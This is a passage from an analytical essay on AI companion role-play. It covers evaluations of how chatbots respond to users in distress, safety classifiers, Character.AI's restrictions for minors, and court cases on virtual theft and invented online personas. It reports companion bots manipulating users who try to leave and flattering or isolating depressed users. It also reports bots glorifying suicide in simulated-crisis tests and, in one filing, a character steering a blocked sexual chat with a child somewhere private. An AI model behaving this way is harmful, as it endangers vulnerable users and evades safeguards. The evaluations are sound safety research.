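Focusing on the fact that a character isn't real can also calm people, as it did for some participants in the virtual version of Milgram's experiment. A user frightened by a horror story might welcome a reminder of this, while a lonely user in a love story might be hurt by it. The effect probably depends on who gives the reminder and when, and perhaps on whether the system then stays out of character long enough to ask how the user is.

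Laestadius and Campos-Castillo made an argument without running an experiment. According to Michigan State University (2026), they urge researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, telling some participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. This suggests that it might help a companion's user more to learn that a tearful message is meant to bring her back to the app than to be told again that the sender is software. The result may not carry over from policy debates to romantic relationships, but that would be easy to test.

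### Whom the averages leave out

All the trials and year-long surveys above studied adults. A teenager may understand that a character is made up and still have less practice at ending a conversation that is going badly, or at keeping one disappointing evening with friends in perspective. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* cites a study in which a third of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction, and one in ten found these conversations more satisfying than those with people. That preference doesn't show that the conversations harmed them.

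*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studies teenagers' overreliance on companions using quotations from Reddit, more than 9,000 of them from the main Character.AI forum. These quotations can show what overreliance is like for those who have it, but not how common it is. There is good reason for concern about minors but very little evidence about cause and effect, and the results for adults do not show that companions are safe for teenagers.

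The trials also provide little evidence about people in crisis. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who go to companions for emotional support. Kirk and colleagues say that reports of mental health crises suggest a path to serious harm for vulnerable users. They monitored their participants' welfare throughout, but an app may not do the same for someone using it alone.

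A person with the delusion that a character is real doesn't know it is fictional, so that knowledge can't protect them. Mallory accepted that such people exist but denied that they are typical. An operator that defends itself by arguing that users know the character is fictional is relying on the typical user, and needs a different argument for the others.

This helps explain why averages and case reports seem to disagree. The trials find small effects or none, while families and users describe ruined months and, in some lawsuits, deaths that they allege a chatbot contributed to. Both can be accurate, because an average near zero may combine people who gained with people who lost, and a trial may miss a rare harm. If a trial of 2,000 people recorded no serious injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of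 participants. Among the 20 million people who use Character.AI each month, that rate would mean 30,000 injuries. The trials could not rule out a number that high, but the calculation does not show that so many injuries occurred.

Participants in Fang and colleagues' study also spent much less time with a chatbot than some users do. They averaged a little over five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Some of the Reddit users in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* posted screenshots showing 19 hours or more of Character.AI in a day. Case reports have the opposite weakness because they cover people who came to harm and leave out those who used the same character without trouble. They usually can't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

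Settling most of this would take two studies. The first would recruit adults who already use AI companions and randomly assign them to different reminders for at least six months. One group would see nothing new, another would see a notice at the start of each conversation, and a third would see a message in which the system stepped out of character during emotional scenes. The researchers would record sleep, loneliness and time with other people, report the results for lonely users separately, and have staff ready to help anyone in distress. They would also need to track participants' behavior as well as their beliefs, since a user may say that a character is unreal and still cancel a holiday for its sake.

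Such a trial would still be too small to detect rare injuries, and researchers could not ethically assign people with delusions or suicidal thoughts to use a companion. They would instead have to compare users who came to serious harm with similar users who did not, working backward through their conversations. This second study could include minors, with proper safeguards. Researchers would need the operators' cooperation, because the operators hold the records.

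## Whether the software can stop the game when something is wrong

When a live role-player starts to shake or cry, the other players can see it and put the story aside, though Montola's interviews showed that they don't always do so. The software receives only the words the user types. To stop at the right moment, it must recognize that a sentence is sincere and then produce a reply that interrupts the story. Some systems recognize distress quite well but still continue the scene.

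### Why characters stay in role

The prompt is part of the reason. Some templates include a rule against ever leaving the story, and even without one, the persona describes a ship's cook and includes nothing about dropping the role to help a user in crisis. The transcript has a similar effect, because after 200 messages of a sea story, the most plausible continuation is another line from the cook.

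Training also makes characters agreeable. Companies train their models on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer to be told they are right. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, name this kind of training as a cause of sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users or echoes their beliefs. Knox and colleagues add that some developers have optimized directly for engagement, as the makers of the companion XiaoIce did. They also distinguish what users want now from what they would want on reflection. Someone trying to quit smoking may still ask for a cigarette, and software built to satisfy requests will serve that immediate want.

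### One sentence with two meanings

Suppose Dana's ship is due in port at dawn and her sailor has been talking about deserting. Around midnight she types, "I won't be here in the morning." She may mean that the sailor will desert, that she is thinking of ending her own life, or both, since a character can be a way to say something too hard to say as oneself.

If the software mistakes a real plea for help for dialogue, the cook answers in role. He might promise not to tell the captain and wish her a safe journey, which would be kind in the story but terrible to say to someone in danger. The software can also make the opposite mistake and interrupt the scene by replacing the cook with a helpline number. Dana then enjoys the game a little less and perhaps loses some patience with the app. But if this happens every week, she will learn to skip the message, and she may skip it when she needs it.

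One death is worse than a great many spoiled scenes, so an operator should accept many false alarms for each plea it catches. It can also make false alarms less disruptive by asking a question first, such as "Stepping out of the story for a moment, is that your sailor talking or you?" Dana can answer briefly, but she may say that it was the sailor when it wasn't.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in conversations about teenagers' mental health, examines what happens after such a question. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, and software plays the teenager. When the chatbot asks about something the teenager has not shared, suggests outside help or sets a limit, the researchers copy the conversation and continue each copy with a different response from the teenager. The teenager has nine possible responses, so a chatbot can't do well just by handling a frank answer.

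### Designs that blur the frame

Some design choices, such as the single text box and the messaging-style screen, make sincere remarks harder to pick out. Memory can do the same. If the software stores "lost her brother" without recording whether the brother was Dana's or the sailor's, it can't later determine whether the loss was real or fictional.

Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, argues that persistent memory strengthens the illusion of a shared history, while users can't see the prompts that produce the character. Boundary confusion was one of the themes in Bhat's anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users, though the survey can't show how common it is. Bhat also notes that many users are already attached to the character from a book or a show.

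A character that insists on being human creates a more serious problem, because it answers a frightened user's "Are you real?" as part of the story. The operator's marketing may make this worse. Character.AI advertises itself as "AI that feels alive", according to the Australian online safety regulator eSafety. Woebot, a mental health chatbot that Bhat describes, frequently reminds users that it isn't human and refers those who talk about suicide to professionals. But Woebot wasn't designed to play a convincing character, and reminders carry risks for lonely users.

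### Saying goodbye

A user who writes "I'm logging off now" has asked to stop about as clearly as anyone can. De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond to such messages. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on the wellness app Flourish and in more than half of the longest conversations they examined.

For the audit, a language model played the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two people classified the replies to the goodbyes. They judged 59% of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

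About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another fifth implied that the character would suffer, and 13% described restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm. Some of these replies are mild, like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so a possessive character may have been following its persona, and the audit can't show that operators planned these replies. But the user was leaving the app, not the scene, and Flourish's replies show that a companion can let users leave.

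To test whether the tactics work, the team then had 1,161 American adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes, send a farewell and receive one of six replies. Those who got an ordinary goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people continued, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who replied after a manipulative message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one person who offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

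The experiment shows that a character's reply can delay people who have already decided to leave. A delay of a minute and a half does little harm, though, and the participants were paid to talk to a character they didn't know. The experiment can't show how the same message affects someone trying to end a conversation at three in the morning with a companion of two years. The tactics may also be bad for business, since another experiment found that they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

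### Simulated users in distress

Researchers can't ethically test an app on people in crisis, so they have language models play the users. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine simulated users for *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Each had either a condition such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or the misogynistic outlook of the "incel" community. Each also had a paid Replika account, with the companion set to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. The simulated user and the companion got acquainted over 40 exchanges before any risky subject came up.

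Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 91% supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4% refused something or set a boundary. About 15% were harmful, but the share rose to 66% when the user had just expressed an intention to do something dangerous. The harmful replies were usually affectionate. Replika told a withdrawn, depressed user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." In the scenario about withdrawal, 47% of its replies were harmful, compared with none in a scenario about active suicidal thoughts. Replika may respond better when a user states the danger explicitly than when it is less obvious.

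A language model labeled the replies as harmful or not, and it agreed with human labels in 86.8% of 250 cases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because if 15% of replies are harmful, calling every reply harmless would be right about 85% of the time. The exact rate of harmful replies is therefore uncertain, but the lack of boundaries is clear. In a repeat of the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were labeled harmful.

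In the summer of 2026, a team from Singapore's media regulator and the research organization FAR.AI ran a harder test. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each between deployed chatbots and simulated users, including teenagers and an elderly widow. The user had suicidal thoughts in half the conversations and an explicit suicide plan in the other half. Another model counted the chatbots' harmful behaviors, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people.

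| System | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Failure to recognize the risk does not explain these results. Grok recognized it in 85% of its conversations but responded badly in almost as many. An explicit suicide plan should also be easier to recognize than Dana's line about the morning, yet Replika's harmful behaviors rose from 6 per conversation to 18 when the user had a plan. In 170 of the companion apps' 240 conversations about a plan, the character glorified suicide, urged the user on or gave dangerous information. The companion apps referred users to crisis help 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the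 general models.

The persona doesn't explain much either. The best friend did almost as badly as the bully, although only the bully's role might call for cruelty. The researchers could not tell whether the operator's prompts, the training or something else in the product was responsible.

These numbers also have weaknesses. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior, but a model assigned the labels. The behavior that increased most at the planning stage was taking the place of professional care, and a third of the experts had disagreed with its definition. A real user might have left before the twentieth turn. But the same model judged every system, and the differences between the best and worst are very large.

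### Whether newer models do better

The goodbye audit dates from 2025, and the 2026 tests examined other behavior, so together they can't show whether the apps have become better at letting users leave. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared older and newer models in *CompanionSafe*. They had ten models play a companion while another model played users who pressed for a particular kind of harmful behavior. Averaged over conversations of one to seven exchanges, GPT-4o mini complied in 36.5% and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna in 3.8%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite complied in 22.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 6.7%.

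So newer models can play a companion and mostly behave safely. The Singapore test did not show this, because its general models were not playing characters and their good results might have disappeared if they had been. But the companions in *CompanionSafe* had only a short character description to follow, and an operator may add an order never to break role. New models also vary, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite gave way in 40.6% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 27% of those that tested for infidelity, though some users might welcome infidelity in a love story.

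The ten models gave way more often in longer conversations, on average in 9.8% of those with a single exchange and 28.1% of those with seven. Testers who ask one question and stop will therefore miss most failures. The increase doesn't prove that characters deteriorate as a story goes on, because longer conversations contain more chances to fail. Even seven exchanges is very short for a companion. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that over four weeks GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere.

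It is not clear that the companion apps have improved along with the models. The two tests of Replika and Character.AI measured harm differently, so they cannot show a trend, but the results from the summer of 2026 were poor however one interprets them.

### Software that watches the conversation

An operator can block unsafe replies without relying on the character by running a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and labels each reply safe or unsafe. The classifier doesn't play a role in the story, and the operator can set it to block a reply before the user sees it.

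The *CompanionSafe* team trained one called CompanionGuard on failures from their own tests and compared it with other models on 857 new examples. The accuracy scores they published imply these counts:

| Classifier | Unsafe replies caught, of 528 | Safe replies wrongly flagged, of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 498 (94%) | 241 (73%) |
| CompanionGuard | 390 (74%) | 89 (27%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 375 (71%) | 118 (36%) |
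| Llama Guard 3 | 82 (16%) | 11 (3%) |

GPT-5.6 Luna misses very little harm but would interrupt constantly, while Llama Guard 3 almost never interrupts but misses most of the harm. The false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the safe examples were conversations cut off just before something went wrong. But even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 were unsafe, a classifier that caught 74% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged only 1% of safe ones would catch 74 unsafe replies out of every 100,000 replies and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

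CompanionGuard also did worse on conversations from real companion users. On one collection of these, its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 77 to 59 out of 100. It checks what the character says, not whether the user is sincere. It might block the cook's wish for a safe journey, but somebody would still have to find out what Dana meant.

### What happens after an alarm

Once the system detects signs of a problem, it can reply outside the character's voice. Some evidence suggests that this is safer. In the Replika test, only one of the 79 replies that redirected the user or set a boundary was harmful. But there were few such replies, and they may have come at moments that were easier to handle.

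A crisis message is simpler to add, since the operator can write it in advance, but it does little good if the character then carries on as before. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a public court filing about a researcher who posed as a 12-year-old on Character.AI. According to the filing, the character said he was 21, and when a filter blocked part of their sexual conversation, he suggested that they continue somewhere private. This is a single secondhand account, but it illustrates how a filter can block part of a conversation while the role-play continues.

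The software can also alert another person. Brinsa reports that in a test of ChatGPT with deliberately high-risk conversations, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning. Four accounts are too few to establish a failure rate. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media reached this verdict after later testing the product and finding failures in five key areas. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so these results apply to role-play only indirectly.

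Session breaks run on a timer, so the software doesn't have to interpret the conversation, but they will interrupt a desperate confession as readily as a cheerful scene. A story could instead have an ending. Knox and colleagues mention Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left. A sea voyage could likewise end in port, with the cook going home to his family. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no major companion platform has deliberately designed an ending.

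### Character.AI's change for minors

In October 2025 Character.AI took a much broader measure, announcing that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that fell over the following weeks. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. The change affected about 10% of the site's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

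The company said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This went beyond the usual promise of better filters and allowed that the conversation itself might be the problem. But it is not evidence that the conversations did harm. Futurism noted that the company cited no internal safety research in its announcement and did not mention the lawsuits accusing it of endangering minors. Those lawsuits gave the company another reason to act.

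A ban for minors works only if the operator knows who is a minor. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* says that Character.AI at first estimated age from the type of character a user chose. This method could mistake an adult who likes high-school stories for a teenager, or a 15-year-old who prefers mafia bosses for an adult. The company planned to combine its own model with outside services such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

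If the age checks mistook one in 20 minors for adults and one in 20 adults for minors, about 100,000 minors would get through and 900,000 adults would have to prove their age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the checks from the start. A year later, state attorneys general told a court that any sale of the company would have to address age checks and child safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

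The sale arose because the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said the platform was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. Closure would end the story for every user at once, including people who have relied on the same character for years.

### False alarms and broken stories

Operators and users have reasonable objections to these interruptions. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are ineffective methods borrowed from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. But the Singapore results make it hard to rely on parents alone, since a parent can't see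 a harmful reply in a private chat as it appears.

Adults who write dark stories may want despair and cruelty in the plot, so a classifier that reacts to such words will interrupt people who use fiction seriously. Someone working through a past trauma may take the interruption as a sign that the subject is too disturbing even for a chatbot. Annoyed users can also switch to tools such as SillyTavern, which lets people run characters on their own models, where no operator is watching.

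Monitoring conversations also puts users' privacy at risk. People tell AI companions things they have told nobody else, and Brinsa reports that a bidder offered $10 million for a package including Character.AI and its users' chat histories. An operator can reduce this risk by checking messages as they arrive and keeping no record of the results, though it then has less to learn from when a check fails.

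These objections apply mainly to interrupting people who want to continue, and they don't apply when a user has asked to stop. The software can return a user's goodbye without checking their age or guessing their state of mind, and the user can continue the story the next day.

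## What courts have treated as real in online worlds

When a player comes to harm in an online world, a judge may have to decide whether it was only a game. Most cases so far come from worlds where people play with each other. *Fantasy Crime* (Brenner, 2008) divides conduct in these worlds by where the harm occurs. Existing criminal law already applies when someone uses an online world to injure a person or take property in the physical world. It is an open question whether the law should intervene if the harm occurs only inside the virtual world.

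Judges and players can disagree about whether a harm is fictional or real. A magic amulet exists only in a game, but the boy who spent weeks earning it is a real person.

### 705 billion gold pieces

Old School RuneScape is a fantasy game that often has more than 100,000 people online at once. Their characters cut wood, mine ore and trade with each other for gold pieces, which buy equipment and help them reach new quests. Andrew Lakeman was a content developer at Jagex, which runs the game. The prosecution alleges that in 2018 he got into 68 players' accounts by hacking or by using colleagues' login details, took about 705 billion gold pieces, and sold them outside the game for Bitcoin and ordinary money. Jagex valued the gold at £543,123.

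No jury had tried these allegations when *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026) reached the Court of Appeal. The judges had to decide only whether taking the gold could be theft if the allegations were true. England's Theft Act 1968 defines theft as dishonestly taking property that belongs to someone else, intending to deprive them of it permanently, and its definition of property includes "other intangible property". The defence argued that the gold was not property of any kind.

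Under the game's rules, players can turn real money into gold only by buying a bond from Jagex, which cost £6 at the time, and trading it to another player for gold that might take 15 hours to earn. Jagex does not buy gold back and forbids players to sell it for real money, but people still sell it through outside websites and chat groups. At the time, £2.70 bought as much gold there as a £6 bond did inside the game.

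The Crown Court judge ruled for the defence. He accepted that the gold had the four marks of property that English civil courts usually look for: it is definable, others can identify it, they can take it over, and it has some permanence. But he thought that property also had to be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it gets in the way of another's. He reasoned that the gold pieces are interchangeable and their supply is infinite, so rich players don't stop newcomers from getting rich too. He concluded that the gold was more like pure information, which English law does not treat as something that can be stolen.

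The Court of Appeal answered by comparing the gold to paper clips. A manufacturer can make an unlimited number of identical paper clips, but each one is still property. Once a player has spent her gold, or someone has moved it to another account, she can't use it, even though the game can produce more for somebody else.

The rule about pure information goes back to a student who took an exam paper, read the questions and returned it. The examiners still knew the questions, so he had not deprived them of that knowledge, whereas the players in Lakeman's case no longer had their gold. The gold consisted of data on Jagex's servers, which someone could in theory copy without depriving anybody. But the Court of Appeal distinguished the gold from the code behind it, because a copy of the code on another computer would be worthless.

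The judges thought the gold passed these civil-law tests, but they based their decision on the Theft Act. They held that the Act covers anything people would ordinarily describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason for an exception. They relied on an older case about export quotas for Hong Kong textiles, in which the judges thought it would be strange if dishonestly depriving an owner of something people could freely buy and sell were not theft.

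On June 8, 2026, three UK Supreme Court justices refused Lakeman permission to appeal because his application raised no arguable point of law, according to the court's *Permission to Appeal* (2026). Such a refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the Court of Appeal's decision in place.

### What Jagex had told its players

Jagex's terms seemed to favor the defence. Under them, players had only a license to use the game, and Jagex could revoke that license at any time. Virtual currency had no "inherent value" or real-world monetary value, and was not the player's "own private property". Jagex could delete a player's currency or discontinue the currency entirely.

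The Court of Appeal was not sure that the terms fully supported the defence. One clause describes a player's currency as a measurement of the extent of the license, which the judges found puzzling because a player with more gold does not have a larger license. But they did not have to settle what the contract meant, because they held that its terms could not determine what counts as property under the Theft Act.

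Their reasoning depends on the different purposes of civil law, which enforces people's rights against each other, and criminal law, which keeps the peace. No civil court would help a drug dealer recover drugs that a rival took, but the rival has still committed theft. For a similar reason, the ban on selling gold did not help the defence. Someone who hires a car and dishonestly sells it has stolen it, even if the hire contract forbade the sale.

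The defence also argued that in-game gold was too insecure to be property if Jagex could delete it at any moment. The judges replied that a melting ice lolly is property, and so are banknotes, even though the Bank of England can withdraw them.

The terms did matter to one argument, the prosecution's claim that players had a contractual right against Jagex to keep exclusive control of their gold. The judges rejected this because the terms let Jagex restrict or delete the gold. A player might therefore find it hard to sue Jagex for deleting her gold, but an employee who secretly sold it could still go to prison. An operator's description of its product can limit what it owes its customers without giving other people permission to take what those customers have.

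If the allegations are true, the game's fiction did not contain the harm, because players lost something that had taken them many hours to earn and that other people would pay for. The loss is also hard to excuse. Someone who joins a game about goblins and giants accepts that a giant may kill her character, but not that a member of staff may empty her account. Castronova made the same distinction in 2004 between a character who steals within a game's rules and a player who hacks the server.

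The Court of Appeal limited its decision to RuneScape gold and said judges should examine other virtual goods case by case. The coat Dana bought for the ship's cook would be a harder case. If she could not resell it or give it to another user, it would have no market price, and it is unclear what a thief could do with it. Tax authorities look at the payment instead. According to the law firm Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice held in March 2026 that selling game currency for real money is a taxable service.

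### An amulet and a mask

Another RuneScape case had reached the Dutch Supreme Court 14 years earlier. On September 6, 2007, a 13-year-old boy was on his way home when two youths who also played the game cycled up beside him and demanded his virtual money and possessions. They made him go to one of their homes, where they hit and kicked him and threatened him with knives until he logged in. They then moved an amulet and a mask from his account to one of theirs. These facts come from the advocate general's advice to the court, as reported in Dommering's article on the case, *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest* (2013).

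A lower court convicted both youths in 2009. One appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld his theft conviction in January 2012 and ordered 144 hours of community service, according to the Associated Press's *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012). The original sentence had been 160 hours, according to the blog post *All your loot are belong to us*.

The beating was clearly real, and the dispute was over whether the youths had also stolen anything. The Dutch Supreme Court had decided in 1921 that electricity could be stolen, but the defence lawyer argued that the amulet and mask were not tangible and, unlike electricity, had no economic value. The judges replied that the objects could be goods even though they were virtual. The boy and his attackers both valued them, the boy had spent time and effort acquiring them, and he alone had controlled them within the game until the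 youths took that control away.

The English judges in Lakeman's case stressed that people trade gold for money. The Dutch judges gave more weight to the hours the boy had put in. The Dutch reasoning could therefore extend to something a user has worked hard on but nobody else would buy.

The game's rules did not excuse the youths either. *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* (2013), a paper on the decision, points out that RuneScape does not allow players to steal items and is designed to prevent it. The youths also attacked the boy outside the game, in a house, with knives. The result might have been different if they had tricked him out of his amulet in a game that invites swindling, such as EVE Online.

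Several Dutch scholars nevertheless thought that theft was the wrong charge. *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* notes that Jagex owned the items throughout and lost nothing, since they only moved between accounts in its own game. It also asks why the court preferred a charge of theft to charges of hacking and the transfer of data. Dommering objects that the distinction between goods and data has become so unclear that people can't tell in advance what the law forbids.

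He also argues that the law dealt with virtual things long before computers. A thief takes a banknote for the value it has because a central bank issued it and people accept it, not for the paper or the number printed on it. The comparison weakens the idea that the amulet was too unreal to steal, since its value also depended on an institution issuing it and other people accepting it. But the amulet is useful only to people who play RuneScape, a much smaller group than the people who accept a central bank's money.

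The English judges gave the Dutch decision limited weight because it applied a different law in a different language. Still, they said it would be "surprising and unsatisfactory" if an English court could not convict someone of robbery on the same facts.

### Land in Second Life

In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a player accused the operator of an online world of taking his property. Linden Research runs Second Life, where people buy land, build on it and trade. The company and its chief executive, Philip Rosedale, had publicly promoted Second Life as a place to make real money. Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, joined and used a software flaw to get a piece of land cheaply at auction, according to the blog post *TOSes in trouble?* (2007). Linden declared the auction invalid and confiscated his property, and Bragg sued both the company and Rosedale.

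Linden replied that Bragg had agreed not to go to court. Its terms of service sent disputes to private arbitrators in San Francisco, and Bragg admitted clicking the "accept" button, according to the law firm Duane Morris. But the judge ruled that the arbitration clause was unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce.

He objected to both how Linden had obtained Bragg's agreement and what the agreement required. Players had to accept the whole contract or stay out, and Game Developer's *Judge Rules Against Second Life Terms of Service* notes that the arbitration clause was in a section headed "miscellaneous". The contract let Linden act against a player on its own authority, while the player could respond only through expensive, confidential arbitration on the other side of the country.

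According to Falzone (2007), in *Virtual Property, Real Litigation*, the judge decided only that the terms could not require Bragg to give up his right to pursue his claims in court. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided who owned the land. Bragg might well have lost, since an operator has good reason to reverse a sale that depended on a software flaw.

*Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc* (2007) is one trial judge's decision in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, and a fairer arbitration clause could survive the same challenge. The case matters here because Linden's advertising did not match its contract. Balkin had argued that an operator that encourages trade should find it harder to keep the law out. An AI service might face a similar objection if it advertises a character as a devoted partner but relies on a clause that calls the same character mere entertainment.

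### Attacks on an avatar

Courts find lost property easier to deal with than assaults on a character, because people can lose money without being touched. The law often defines sexual assault by physical contact, which an attack on an avatar (the figure that represents a user in a virtual world) may not involve.

Police have occasionally investigated such attacks. *From Virtual Rape to Meta-rape* (McGlynn and Rigotti, 2025) mentions a 2007 Belgian investigation into an alleged attack in Second Life, in which one user took control of another's avatar, much as Mr. Bungle had in LambdaMOO. The investigation led to no charges. In 2024 British newspapers reported that police were investigating an alleged sexual attack by several strangers on a teenage girl's avatar in virtual reality. The police said she had suffered the same psychological trauma as the victim of a physical attack. Some commentators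 called the crime imaginary and said she could have taken off her headset.

In English law, sexual assault is the intentional sexual touching of another person without consent. Lawyers generally assume that the offence does not apply to avatars, because an avatar's hand does not touch anyone's body. But some virtual reality equipment vibrates against the user's body when another avatar makes contact, and McGlynn and Rigotti argue that a person who causes this sensation touches the victim through an avatar. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 includes touching with "anything else" and "through anything", which courts have applied to touching with an object or through clothing.

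The argument is fairly persuasive when the victim is wearing a device that presses or vibrates against her. It would be much weaker if she only saw the attack on a screen, and it would hardly work for text. McGlynn and Rigotti themselves expect police and prosecutors to be reluctant to adopt it. The law against exposing one's genitals did not specify that the exposure had to be physical, so it could have covered men who send unwanted pictures of theirs. But the authorities consistently rejected that reading, and Parliament eventually had to create a separate offence.

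The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 may be more useful because it does not require touching. It covers someone who pursues a course of conduct that he knows, or ought to know, amounts to harassment. McGlynn and Rigotti see no reason why it should not cover a user whose avatar repeatedly follows, threatens or gropes another. But a course of conduct means at least two incidents, so a single attack would not qualify, however bad. A defendant could also argue that a reasonable person would not have recognized behavior in a virtual world as harassment, and this argument becomes stronger as more people dismiss such attacks as unreal.

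These are proposals for how courts should read the law, and McGlynn and Rigotti cite no conviction based on them. They also want a new offence of "intimate intrusion", broad enough to cover violations of sexual autonomy committed with any technology. Sweden already has a broad offence against acts that violate a person's sexual integrity.

An act can cause harm without being a criminal offence. The woman who played legba at LambdaMOO cried over an attack that would fail the touching test. The criminal law leaves many cruel acts unpunished, so the lack of an offence is poor evidence that a fictional frame contained the damage.

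### Two people who did not exist

In two American cases, a person wrote to somebody as an invented character and a death followed. The victims believed the characters were real, so neither case involved a fiction that both sides had agreed to.

In 2006, Megan Meier, a 13-year-old girl in Missouri, began exchanging messages on the social network MySpace with a 16-year-old boy called Josh Evans. According to prosecutors, Lori Drew, the mother of a girl Megan knew, had worked with others to invent Josh. He flirted with Megan for some weeks, then turned on her and told her that the world would be better without her. She took her own life the same day.

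Missouri prosecutors brought no charges because they did not think any state law fit what had happened. Federal prosecutors in California, where MySpace was based, then charged Drew under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. MySpace's terms required users to give truthful information about themselves. The prosecutors argued that anyone who deliberately broke those terms used MySpace's computers without authorization.

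In *United States v. Drew*, the jury rejected the more serious charges, which required that Drew had used the site to inflict emotional distress, but convicted her of lesser offences based on unauthorized use of the site. The judge overturned those convictions in 2009. He reasoned that if breaking a website's terms were enough for a crime, a person who lied about their height on a dating site might be a criminal. People would not have fair warning of what was illegal, and the police could pick almost anyone to prosecute.

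The case failed because prosecutors tried to punish a cruel deception with a law about access to computers, and had to rely on MySpace's terms of service to apply it. The failure did not depend on Josh being fictional. Missouri had meanwhile broadened its harassment law to cover electronic messages.

*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* involved a law about suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young female nurse. He looked for people considering suicide, pretended to sympathize, encouraged them to go through with it, and made suicide pacts he did not intend to keep. Two of them died, a man in England in 2005 and a young woman in Canada in 2008.

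In 2011 a Minnesota judge convicted him under a state law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting suicide. Three years later the state's Supreme Court struck out the words "advises" and "encourages" because they violated the constitutional right to free speech. Suicide was not illegal in Minnesota, so he had not incited anyone to commit a crime. The court also rejected the argument that his lies left his speech unprotected, because speech does not lose constitutional protection merely by being false.

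The court kept the ban on assisting suicide. Assistance can consist entirely of words, but the words have to help a person carry out the act, and general encouragement is not enough. The case went back to the trial judge, who found Melchert-Dinkel guilty of assisting the man's suicide and of attempting to assist the woman's. An appeal court later upheld the first conviction and reversed the second.

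Melchert-Dinkel gained his victims' trust by posing as a nurse he had invented. The law did not punish him for inventing her, but the judges attributed everything she wrote to him and did not accept the character as an excuse.

### Where "only a game" gave way

The property cases suggest that courts will treat a virtual object as real for legal purposes if someone has taken it and deprived its holder of something valuable outside the fiction. Market price is good evidence of that value, and the Dutch judges also accepted time and effort. Neither the English nor the Dutch judges had to decide that the fantasy itself was real. The boy had lost an amulet he had worked for, even though it had no protective power outside the game.

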